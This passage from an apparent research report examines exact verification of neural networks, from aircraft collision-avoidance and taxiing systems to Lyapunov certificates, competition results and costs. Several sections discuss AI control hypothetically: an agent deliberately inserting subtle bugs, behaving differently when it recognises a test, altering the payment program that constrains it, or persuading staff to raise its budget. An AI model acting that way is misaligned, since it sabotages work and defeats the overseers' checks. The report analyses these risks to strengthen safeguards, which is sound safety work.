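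Some attacks outside Tether's scope involve background programs or databases that it cannot trace in detail, though it can detect and block contact with them. Others break no rule about files or networks. An agent that deliberately puts a subtle bug in code it is supposed to write would presumably be in this second group. To catch it, the operator would need a monitor that judges the code's purpose, and would again have no precise property to prove.

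## How do certificates for parts add up to a safety argument for a system?

Tether's proof about its policy protects a company's files only if the software that records the agent's commands also works. A proof about one part usually shows that the part behaves well as long as the other parts do. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a standard way to combine such proofs. Capucci and Myers credit the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026). *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applied it to systems that contain neural networks.

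### A chain of three parts

Suppose a delivery vehicle with a top speed of 4 metres per second must stop before it reaches a wall. A sensor measures the distance, a small network computes a braking command, and the brakes carry it out.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The air is clear | The reading is within 0.5 m of the true distance |
| Network | The reading is at most 12 m and the speed at most 4 m/s | The braking command is at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
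| Brakes | The command is at least 0.9 | After at most half a second, the vehicle loses at least 1 m/s of speed every second |

Each part's guarantee has to imply the next part's assumption. When the wall is 11.5 metres away, the reading is at most 12 metres, so the network brakes hard. The vehicle travels at most 2 metres before the brakes act and another 8 while stopping, so it stops at least 1.5 metres from the wall. An exact verifier could easily prove the network's guarantee, because the network has only two inputs.

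In fog, the sensor's error might grow to 3 metres. The vehicle could then be 9.5 metres from the wall while the sensor reads 12.5, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the network brakes at that reading. The vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, so it might hit the wall even though the proof about the network would still be correct.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write the rule with triples. ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system which contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The simplest rule is:

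if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩.

Here "true" is an assumption that always holds, and M₁ ‖ M₂ is the two components running together. In the example, M₂ is the sensor in clear air, A is the condition that its readings are accurate, and M₁ is everything else.

The vehicle forms a loop, because braking changes the distance the sensor measures next. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, note that such circular reasoning is harder than reasoning along a one-way chain. One way to avoid assuming the conclusion is to argue step by step through time. In Capucci and Myers's version, each part must satisfy two conditions: if its state is safe now and its input meets its assumption, its next state is safe; and whenever its state is safe, its output meets its guarantee. The parts' guarantees,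 together with the assumption about the outside world, must also imply every part's assumption. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

### When the sensor is a large network

Suppose the system uses, instead of the distance sensor, a camera and a large network that estimates distance from pictures. The sensor's guarantee then becomes a claim about every picture the camera could take, and nobody can write down that set.

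Păsăreanu and colleagues studied this problem for a taxiing aeroplane. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

Researchers considered it infeasible to prove that the camera and TaxiNet meet a given assumption, so they worked out what the rest of the system needs from these two components. Their model left out the camera and the network and let the network's estimates take any value. A program then started from the states in which the plane has left the taxiway or turned too far, worked backwards, and ruled out every estimate that could lead there. The result is the weakest assumption that keeps the plane safe, which means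 that in the model a perception system is safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

With three ranges of position and three of heading, the model of the controller and the plane has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges of position, these numbers grow to 92,709 and 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

Many wrong estimates are harmless. For example, when the plane is well to the right of the centre line and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left. A specification that allows these harmless errors seems better for TaxiNet than local robustness, since it rules out only errors that could endanger the plane.

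Nobody can prove that TaxiNet meets this specification for all real images, but a monitor can check its estimates as the plane moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated how often the monitor would have to intervene, using TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images. The probability of at least one intervention approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. The plane therefore needs a safe response, such as stopping, that it can use regularly.

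For networks with only a few inputs, local certificates can sometimes support a safety argument for the whole system. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest grouping examples that have the same label and proving that the label stays the same in a region around each group's centre. During operation, a safety controller can check whether the current input is in one of these regions and be more cautious if it isn't. This approach is much less promising for camera images, which rarely fall inside a verified region.

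### Following the loop forwards

Closed-loop verification treats the network and its surroundings as one system. If x_t is the state at step t, π is the network that chooses an action and f describes how the world responds, then

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)).

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier can check such a system step by step. The verifier takes a box that contains every possible starting state and computes a second box that contains every state the system could reach in one step. It then does the same for the second box, and so on. If no box contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for all the steps computed.

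The difficulty is that each box may be too large, and the next step starts from all of it. Take the system

x_{t+1} = x_t − ½ReLU(x_t) + ½ReLU(−x_t),

which halves x at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. But a verifier that passes intervals through the formula gets −1.5 to 1.5, then −2.25 to 2.25. After ten steps its box extends to 58 on either side, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero. Linear relaxation gives the correct range here, but for most systems it leaves a gap that can grow from step to step.

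### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice from second to second would avoid near-collisions, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude coming within 500 feet of each other.

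Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from the near-collisions instead of following all possible encounters forwards. They divided the near-collisions into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, the equations of motion give the exact states that could have led to it one second earlier. Their program discarded any earlier state in which the networks would have given different advice, then went back another second. If it reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it had found a complete path from ordinary flight to a near-collision.

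The program rounded each state to a grid point and ran the networks there to get their advice. The analysis is therefore exact only for a system that rounds its inputs the same way. Bak and Tran replayed the paths on the original networks, without rounding, to check that the near-collisions were real.

The search usually found an unsafe case in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into the path. In another, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was too late.

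Random simulation would have found some of these failures. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, but only about seven in 150 million when the altitudes were converging. The simulations also missed unsafe cases at less extreme combinations of speeds. With converging altitudes, no near-collision in the simulations involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

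A 32-minute search found no path to a near-collision for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This proves the system is safe in that speed range, if it rounds its inputs and the ideal assumptions hold.

The earlier proofs concerned single decisions, so none of this contradicts them. Bak and Tran didn't need a neural network verifier for the closed-loop result because they only had to run the networks on a grid. This method works for a network of any size, provided it has few inputs. With many inputs, the grid would have too many points.

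### What closed-loop tools can handle

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify systems with a physical component. In its 2026 category for neural network controllers, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Six of the benchmarks show the range of results.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
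|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | 10 s | Proved in 3 cases, refuted in 5 |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools refuted it |
| Quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starting states |
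| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool settled it |

At least one tool settled every case in 10 of the 12 benchmarks, all except docking and the balanced pole. For the pole, CORA reduced the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original length, leaving only 2.6% of the original volume. For docking, simulations suggested that the controller works, but CORA's boxes grew too large to prove it.

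The controllers are tiny. Sasaki and colleagues report that none has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they check a single decision. The set of solved cases was essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster.

Small changes to the model of a system can reverse a verification result. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles and stays there. A fourth tool, immrax, found a violation when it treated the network as acting continuously. An engineer who relied on the proof would also have to check that the real controller's timing matched the model.

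### Claims about all future time

A proof that covers five seconds of flight leaves out the sixth. A Lyapunov function can cover all future time with a check of a single step. It is a function V that measures how far the system is from its target state x*, in a way that resembles energy. Write g(x) for the state that follows x. Li and colleagues give two conditions:

1. V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else.
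2. V(g(x)) is less than V(x) for every x other than x*.

The check covers only a limited region, so the system must also stay inside it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore require that for every state x in a box B with V(x) < ρ,

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is also in B.

The constant κ is between 0 and 1. If the system starts in the box with V below ρ, its next state is also in the box, and V is lower than before. The condition therefore applies again at every later step. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, V is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps.

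In the earlier example, which halves x at each step, V(x) = |x| satisfies the conditions with κ = ½. Checking this once proves that x converges to zero, even though the interval method's boxes kept growing. A verifier can check such conditions by treating the controller, the equations of motion and V as one function of x.

The function h for the braking car was a barrier certificate, which proves that a system never enters an unsafe state but not that it reaches a target. A Lyapunov function V can prove both. If V is at least ρ in every unsafe state, a system that starts in the verified region can never enter any of those states.

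Shi and colleagues applied the method to a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must hover at one point. Its state consists of two coordinates, a tilt angle and the rates at which these three change. They trained the controller and V together, in a way that made the verifier's bounds tight. Training took 1.5 hours, and α,β-CROWN then checked the result in 49 seconds. The verified region was 16 times as large as the one from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which had taken 1.1 hours to check. It fills about 1% of the box of states they considered, but a six-dimensional box with 46% of the original width in each direction has the same volume.

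In a harder version, the quadrotor has to estimate its state from six lidar beams. Checking this version took 48 minutes and 2.7 billion subproblems, compared with 154 million subproblems for the easier version. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only systems with few dimensions, and they assume the equations of motion are known.

VNN-COMP includes a similar quadrotor problem. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a version that contains the equations of motion. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 version uses a small ReLU network to imitate the quadrotor's motion, and that the whole model has only 275 parameters. This makes the problem easier for many verifiers, but the proof then covers only the imitation. To apply it to the real quadrotor, an engineer would have to bound the imitation's error and show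 that V still falls despite it.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British government research programme, treats Lyapunov functions as a model for many kinds of certificate. AI would do the hard work of finding a certificate, and a small, trusted program would check it. The quadrotor fits this pattern because checking took much less time than training. Capucci and Myers, whose work the same agency funds, show how to combine Lyapunov functions for separate parts into a claim about a whole system, but leave practical tools for later work.

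### Using a generator to describe images

To check a system that uses a camera, a verifier needs a set of images it can work with. One solution is to put an image generator in front of the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and produces the view from a car with another vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

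This reduces the input from thousands of pixel values to five numbers. Setting a range for each number describes a range of whole scenes, which a norm ball around one photograph cannot do. Another benchmark uses the same approach for a taxiing aircraft. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers from −0.8 to 0.8 that stand for changes in the environment. The combined network turns the aircraft's state into a steering command, so it could also be part of a closed-loop proof.

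The proof depends on the generator producing every picture that matters. If its training images included no wet taxiways, it may be unable to produce reflections, and the proof would not cover them. Four numbers also cannot describe every detail of a taxiway, so a real photograph will almost never match a generated one exactly.

Local robustness might help here. Suppose every real picture is within δ of a generated picture of the same situation. The verifier could then allow changes of up to δ to the generator's output, and its proof would cover the real pictures too. Engineers could test this assumption on a sample of photographs by searching for the closest generated match to each one. But the necessary δ may well be too large for a verifier to handle, especially if distance is measured pixel by pixel.

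Another weakness of the driving benchmark is that its perception network, which estimates the distance, was trained together with the generator, so the two could share mistakes. If the generator drew vehicles too small, the perception network might have learned to expect that, and the proof would succeed even though the estimates were wrong for real photographs. A more convincing test would use a separately trained perception network.

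### Certifying a sample

If nobody can define all the relevant inputs, engineers can certify a random sample of them instead. Suppose they draw 1,000 operating points from the conditions in which the system will work, and a verifier certifies the network at every one. Let p be the share of all such points at which the network has no certificate. The probability of drawing 1,000 certified points in a row is

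(1 − p)^1000,

which is below 5% if p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of operating points lack a certificate.

A rate of 0.3% is less reassuring over a long period, because it allows about three decisions without a certificate in the next 1,000. A system that makes one decision per second would make 1,000 decisions in 17 minutes. A decision without a certificate may well be correct, but the evidence doesn't guarantee it. To lower the limit on this rate to one in a million, the engineers would need to certify about three million points without a failure. At one second per point, that would take one machine 35 days, which might be worthwhile for an aircraft.

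The decisions in a closed loop are also not independent. If low sunlight confuses a camera, it may do so for many seconds, and several bad decisions together are much more dangerous than the same number spread over a day. It would be better to sample whole journeys and certify every decision in each. If this succeeded for a thousand journeys, it would support the claim that at most 0.3% of journeys include an uncertified decision.

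The calculation does not cover changed conditions, such as a new airport, a different camera or the first snow of winter, unless the sample included them. It also fails if an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Assembling the safety case

A hypothetical safety case for the taxiing plane could combine these methods.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The plane stays on the taxiway if the estimates are acceptable | A search through every state of the controller and plane model | The plane moves as the model predicts |
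| The estimates are acceptable for every generated picture and small changes to it | A proof about the generator and the perception network | The verifier is correct, and rounding in the deployed program does not matter |
| Real pictures are close enough to generated ones | Tests on randomly chosen journeys | Future conditions resemble those journeys |
| The plane stops safely if the monitor detects an unacceptable estimate | A proof about the monitor and tests of the brakes | The monitor keeps running, and stopping is safe |

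Exact verification contributes mainly to the second claim. Suppose that, without a proof, the perception network might give an unacceptable estimate for up to 0.1% of generated pictures, and that up to 0.3% of real pictures are unlike any generated one. A perfect proof would reduce the combined limit from 0.4% to 0.3%. Better evidence that the generator is realistic could reduce it by more.

As AI takes over finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools for people to examine them. A regulator would also need good reason to believe that a supplier's proof applies to the system actually delivered. Both points seem right for the taxiing plane, where the most doubtful entries are in the last column of the table.

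### From an aeroplane to an AI agent

Assume-guarantee reasoning works for any component, including a general-purpose AI agent. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company, and a separate payment program rejects any payment larger than the remaining budget. If the budget starts at zero or above, no permitted payment can take it below zero. This is a barrier condition, and it means the agent can never spend more than the starting budget.

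The proof assumes nothing about the agent's choices, so it would hold even if the agent were trying to overspend, just as the analysis of the taxiing plane allowed for estimates that were arbitrarily wrong. For a system that might behave deceptively, this is a major advantage over evidence about average behaviour. As with Tether, though, the proof concerns an ordinary program rather than a neural network. It also does not show that the agent buys sensible things or pays honest suppliers.

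Other steps are harder to transfer. As with a chatbot, no equations describe how people will respond to what the agent writes, so a verifier cannot calculate which states the agent can reach. A Lyapunov function would also need a measurable target state. An engineer could supply equations and a target for a budget or a set of files, but not for the agent's work as a whole.

Sampling is possible for any agent, but verifiers cannot currently certify a frontier model at each sampled point, so the method amounts to ordinary testing. The sample may also be unrepresentative because the agent, unlike a taxiing plane's camera, might recognise a test and behave differently in real use.

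The agent may also be able to interfere with the parts that constrain it. Unlike TaxiNet, which cannot rewrite the plane's controller, an agent with access to the company's computers might alter the payment program. The safety case therefore needs a further claim that the agent cannot do this. Engineers can state that claim precisely, and some evidence suggests that such proofs hold up in practice. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software, including the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. But the agent could also persuade an employee to raise the budget, which no proof about the software would prevent.

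## Where is exact verification worth its computational cost?

In the safety case for the taxiing plane, a perfect proof lowered one error limit from 0.4% to 0.3%. Before seeking such an improvement, an engineer would want to know how much computing it takes and whether a method that needs less computing could provide most of it.

Exact verification is most likely to be worthwhile when the property involves few inputs, experts accept it as complete, the weights rarely change, a failure would have serious consequences, and methods that use less compute return "unknown".

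Having few inputs makes verification easier because a verifier can split the input region as well as the ReLUs. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN can divide a region into tens of thousands of boxes and bound many of them at once on a GPU. Cutting each of five inputs into eight ranges gives 8^5 = 32,768 boxes, each narrow in every direction, so the bounds become tight. With 3,072 inputs, the same number of boxes is only enough to halve the ranges of 15 inputs. Only quantities that can vary independently count, so an image classifier effectively has one input if only the brightness of the picture changes.

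With very few inputs, however, testing every point on a grid may work as well as exact verification. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and 100 values for each gives ten billion points. Running the network once takes about 26,000 arithmetic operations, so a GPU that performs ten trillion per second would finish in about half a minute. With ten inputs, the same test would take about 8,000 years. If the deployed system rounds its inputs to the same grid, the test is a proof, because it covers every input the network can receive. Exact verification is therefore most useful when a grid would be too large, or when the inputs are continuous.

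A proof can replace tests when experts accept that the proven property covers everything they care about. If it covers only part of that, they still have to run most of the tests.

Each proof applies to a single set of weights, so it doesn't cover the network after retraining. The owner can sometimes keep the old proof by showing that, across the region it covers, the new network's outputs differ from the old ones by less than the proof's safety margin. But that comparison is also a verification problem, and may be no easier than verifying the new network from scratch.

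Exact verification is worth more computation when failures would do serious harm, especially if an attacker might search for rare faults. It is useful only when faster methods leave the question open, meaning that quick bounds don't prove the property and attacks don't find a counterexample.

### What does the search add?

One entry in the 2026 competition helps to measure this. Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple as a deliberately basic tool, which first searches for a counterexample with a standard attack and then tries to prove the property with incomplete bounds. It never splits a problem. Its bounds come from the same library as those of α,β-CROWN, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the exact search contributes. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the main track:

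| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Proofs | 544 | 1,982 |
| Total settled | 1,551 | 3,164 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. An attack can therefore provide most of the benefit if the main goal is to find faults. The extra computation for exact verification is much easier to justify when someone needs a guarantee.

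The comparison probably exaggerates the value of splitting. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and the organisers count it as taking part in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. Some benchmarks also exclude problems that quick bounds can prove.

Exact verifiers are complete, meaning that they are guaranteed to answer every query if given unlimited time. When α,β-CROWN reaches its time limit, it returns "unknown", just as an incomplete verifier does. In practice, the benefit of an exact verifier is that more computing time may produce more answers.

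In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) tested verification tools on 690 difficult robustness problems for five small image classifiers. They chose the size of the pixel changes so that a first round of bounds could not settle any of the problems. With 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN settled 307 (44%), NeuralSAT settled 343 (50%), and the better version of their own tool, Oliva, settled 539 (78%). All the tools ran on an ordinary eight-core processor, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for GPUs.

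Oliva first searches the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It estimates this from the number of splits that led to a subproblem and how badly the bounds allow the property to fail there. Compared with ordinary branch-and-bound using the same bounds, its median speed-up was 2.2 times, with results ranging from 50 times slower to 81 times faster. It helps most when the property is false, because one counterexample ends the search. To prove a true property, the verifier must rule out a counterexample in every subproblem, whatever the order. Oliva's advantage would therefore be smaller for users who mainly need proofs that properties hold.

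### Sampling instead of proving

A statistical method runs the network on a sample of inputs and draws a conclusion about the rest. The 200 CIFAR-100 problems in the 2025 competition illustrate how this compares with the alternatives. The benchmark's proposers had removed images that a basic bounding method could verify, so that method alone would presumably have proved almost nothing. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, limited to 100 seconds per problem, produced 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples and left 71 problems open.

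The tool NNV reported that the property held in 190 of the 200 problems. Its developers had added a method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled outputs to calculate a range that should contain a new output with a chosen probability. They say this method scales better to large networks, and NNV probably used it here. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29 of the same problems, so at least 19 of NNV's answers must conflict with those counterexamples. NNV won this benchmark under the organisers' exact scoring. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they counted 19 of NNV's results as wrong and gave it no points.

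NNV's guarantees may still have been correct in their own terms, since they concern random inputs rather than ones an attacker chooses.

On a small network, sampling may not even save much time. With a limit of 20 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safeNLP problems. It proved only 433 and disproved the rest, while SobolBox, another tool that relies on sampling, got credit for 795 proofs on the same problems.

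### Using the tools without their developers

The developers of competition tools can adapt them to the benchmarks in advance. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), König, Bosman and colleagues instead ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as a company without specialist knowledge might. They tested the verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier research, with 100 images for each. In the main experiment, each pixel could change by up to 0.012 (about 3/255), and the tools had an hour per problem. The whole study used about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

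For the ReLU networks without pooling layers, the results were:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Settled by the best CPU tool | 1,799 (VeriNet) | 915 (Neurify) |
| Its average time | 263 s | 235 s |
| Settled by the best GPU tool | 2,247 (β-CROWN) | 2,332 (BaDNB) |
| Its average time | 96 s | 116 s |
| Proofs from all GPU tools together | 2,180 | 102 |
| Counterexamples from all GPU tools together | 128 | 2,262 |

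The averages include only problems that at least one tool of the same type settled, and they count a failure as a full hour.

The best tool settled 93% of the CIFAR-10 problems, but 96% of the GPU tools' answers were counterexamples. A good attack might well have found most of these in seconds. The networks weren't robust to changes of this size, so a verifier that used more compute could not have certified them.

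König and colleagues also estimated that GPU time cost 46.9 times as much as CPU time, so 77 seconds on a GPU cost about the same as an hour on a CPU. Even when limited to those 77 seconds, GPU tools were the most cost-efficient choice in many cases. Running two CPU tools for half an hour each settled slightly more problems than running the best one for an hour (963 instead of 915 for CIFAR-10).

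Many failures had causes other than a lack of time. On CIFAR-10, the CPU tools failed mostly because of unexplained errors or errors related to the network's structure. On 500 problems with max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each patch, the CPU tools solved five and the GPU tools solved 192. A company might therefore spend more on an engineer to adapt the network to the tool than on computers to run the tool.

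### Training a network to be easy to verify

Developers can reduce the computing time that proofs need by training networks so that the verifier's bounds stay tight. Konstantin Kaulen trained the six networks described earlier this way, but exact verification still used 35 days of computing time on properties that reached the time limit without an answer.

Timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Kaulen trained two CIFAR-10 networks of different widths to withstand changes of up to 2/255. α,β-CROWN certified the correct label for 66.0% of the test images on the narrower network and ran out of time on 6.6%. On the wider one, the figures were 60.3% and 14.3%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. Even with more than 15 minutes per image, the verifier could not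 establish which network was more robust.

Training networks to withstand input changes of up to 8/255 left far fewer properties unresolved, but for most uses the loss of accuracy would outweigh the benefit of easier proofs.

The trade-off looks better in control engineering. An engineer who wants a quadrotor to hover can use any controller that flies well enough, and so can choose one that is easy to verify. Shi and colleagues did this when they trained a controller together with its Lyapunov function, and the final check took less than a minute.

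### A cost decision

Suppose a company wants to check 10,000 properties of a network before each release. An attack and quick bounds take one second per property and leave 20% undecided. Exact search takes an average of ten minutes on each of these, including the cases where it runs out of time, and a suitable machine costs $2 an hour. The exact search then costs

10,000 × 0.2 × (1/6 hour) × $2 ≈ $667

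per version of the network, compared with about $6 for the cheap methods. The search would take one machine two weeks. The yearly cost depends on how often the company retrains the network:

| Retraining | Exact search per year | Machines running all the time | Break-even reduction in the yearly risk of a $10 million accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | $667 | – | 1 in 15,000 |
| Every week | $35,000 | 2 | 1 in 290 |
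| Every day | $243,000 | 14 | 1 in 41 |

For an aircraft component that changes once a year, $667 is trivial, and writing the specification would probably cost much more. If an engineer spends three months on it at a cost of $50,000, the break-even reduction in the first year rises to about 1 in 200. Computing time becomes the main expense only when the company retrains often.

Exact search can only help with the 2,000 undecided properties, because methods that need less computation settle the others. If better bounds left only 2% undecided, the exact search would take a tenth as much computation, but there would also be fewer properties in which it could find a fault. If the search returns "unknown" for many of the hardest properties, the company may run it and still not know whether to release the network.

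### Candidates from industry

The competition includes several networks with practical uses. Kaulen and colleagues give these results for α,β-CROWN in 2025:

| Use | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases and video streaming | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Malware detection | 131 | 19 | 0 |

All four remained benchmarks. The competition reports do not mention a proof that changed what anyone deployed.

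A learned database index uses a neural network to predict where a record is stored, and the verified property limits how far the prediction can be from the true position. This is close to a complete specification, since the limit determines how far the database has to search. But the owner can also measure the error by running the network on every stored record, and may have to retrain the network when the data changes.

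The proofs also apply to a substitute for the original design. A learned index normally uses a tree of small networks, in which one network's prediction determines which runs next. Verifiers could not handle that step well, so the researchers trained a single larger network instead.

Other networks in this benchmark estimate how many records a query will return or choose the quality of a video stream. Some of the properties to be verified require a larger input to produce a larger output. A violation might make a database slow or a video blurry, which hardly justifies a proof that takes a lot of computation.

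Power-flow networks predict how to run an electricity grid. The properties to verify are that power balances at every junction and that line flows, generator outputs and voltages stay within their limits. Failures could be very costly, and engineers agree on the physical limits.

An operator could use the same limits more simply, though, by calculating how far each real prediction violates them and using a conventional method whenever the violation is too large. The benchmark already adds a second part to the network that does this calculation. Such a check would cover whatever demand actually occurs, while the proofs cover small changes around a known pattern of demand. The proposers acknowledge that these changes don't exactly match physical laws.

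**Aircraft maintenance** seems the strongest case of the four. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that use sensor readings to estimate how much longer a part such as a bearing will last. Some properties limit how much the estimate can change when a few readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction, or to stay in an expected range for certain inputs. Such a network might stay unchanged for years, and an estimate that is much too long could be dangerous. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 problems, and the 23 counterexamples would give the engineers specific cases to investigate.

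**Malware detection** meets fewer of the conditions. α,β-CROWN settled all 150 problems, but a malware author can completely rewrite a program instead of making small changes. Developers would also have to keep retraining the classifier to recognise new malware.

### The runway object classifier

Airbus has come closer to using verification in development. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) studies an Airbus network that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people in small greyscale images taken from a taxiing plane. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 85.3% of the test images correctly.

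They checked its robustness to noise, brightness and contrast. Noise can change every pixel separately, but a change in brightness adds the same number b to all of them. They therefore put an extra layer in front of the network that computes

xᵢ = x′ᵢ + b,

where x′ᵢ is the original value of pixel i. With the original picture fixed, the verifier only has to consider different values of b. The same layer can also combine brightness with noise.

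Elboher and colleagues wanted results for 30 combinations of noise and brightness for each picture. Many of these results follow from others, because a network that is robust to a large change is robust to every smaller one, and a counterexample to a small change also refutes robustness to larger ones. They avoided 59% of the queries by following the boundary between success and failure, and ran the remaining 13,231. A binary search avoided 62%.

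The work was still slow, taking up to 6¼ hours for a single query and up to 80 hours for a single picture. The noise and brightness analysis finished for 1,097 of the 1,145 pictures that the network had labelled correctly.

The network was much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can partly reduce camera noise but cannot control the weather or the time of day. Airbus never intended to use this network on real flights, but Elboher and colleagues say that analyses like theirs are helping to develop more robust models. Verification has therefore influenced design work, though it did not determine whether a plane could use the network. An attack search might also have revealed, with much less computation, that noise was the main weakness, but it could not have shown that a picture was safe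 from every change within the limits.

### What aviation certification rewards

Collins Aerospace expects authorities to require high-assurance methods before they approve machine learning in safety-critical aircraft functions. Part of the task is to show that a network has no unintended functions. In 2023, the company and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published a report on formal methods.

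The exhaustive check in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* illustrates that an applicant whose network has few inputs can offer complete evidence without branch-and-bound. Exact verifiers have a clearer advantage when the inputs are continuous or too numerous for a grid, as in the maintenance networks, which have 400 to 800 inputs.

For cameras, the obstacle is still the specification, since a proof about brightness and noise leaves out rain on the lens.

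### Which parts of a frontier AI system pass?

The same conditions can be applied to a frontier model and to the smaller components around it.

| Component | Few inputs? | Accepted property? | Stable weights? | Cheap methods fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Linear probe | No | No | No | No |
| Probe with hidden layers | No | No | No | Often |
| Small text filter, as in safeNLP | Yes (30) | No | Possibly | Sometimes |
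| Barrier certificate for a robot that a large model controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Small network that controls a data centre's cooling | Yes | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |

Failures could do serious damage in all of these cases, so whether exact verification is worthwhile depends on the other conditions. The barrier certificate is the best candidate. The cooling controller also meets the conditions, since engineers can agree on a maximum temperature and model how the building heats up, but a proof about the controller would give us no information about the AI running on the computers.

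Probes fail more than one condition. Duan's results suggest that developers may need to retrain or realign them whenever they update the large model, and they would then have to repeat the verification. A linear probe needs no search, because a simple formula gives the exact answer over a box of activations. A probe with hidden layers needs one, but nobody has defined a region of activations that experts accept as "all harmful prompts". The text filter has the same problem, even though verifiers can settle its properties in seconds. Reducing the computation needed for exact verification would not solve this problem for either.

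A more promising use might be a small network that decides when a person must review an AI agent's action. Suppose its inputs are the amount of money involved, the number of files affected and a risk score from another model. Its developers could require that raising any of these never cancels a review. This property is clear and involves few inputs, and an exact verifier could probably prove it quickly. But the developers could also guarantee it without a verifier by making all the network's weights, except its biases, zero or positive. A ReLU network's output then can never fall when an input rises. Exact verification would be worth the computation only if this restriction made the network noticeably worse at choosing which actions to review. The proof's usefulness would also depend on the risk score being reliable, and that score would probably come from a model too large to verify.

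## Would the same effort do more for advanced AI elsewhere?

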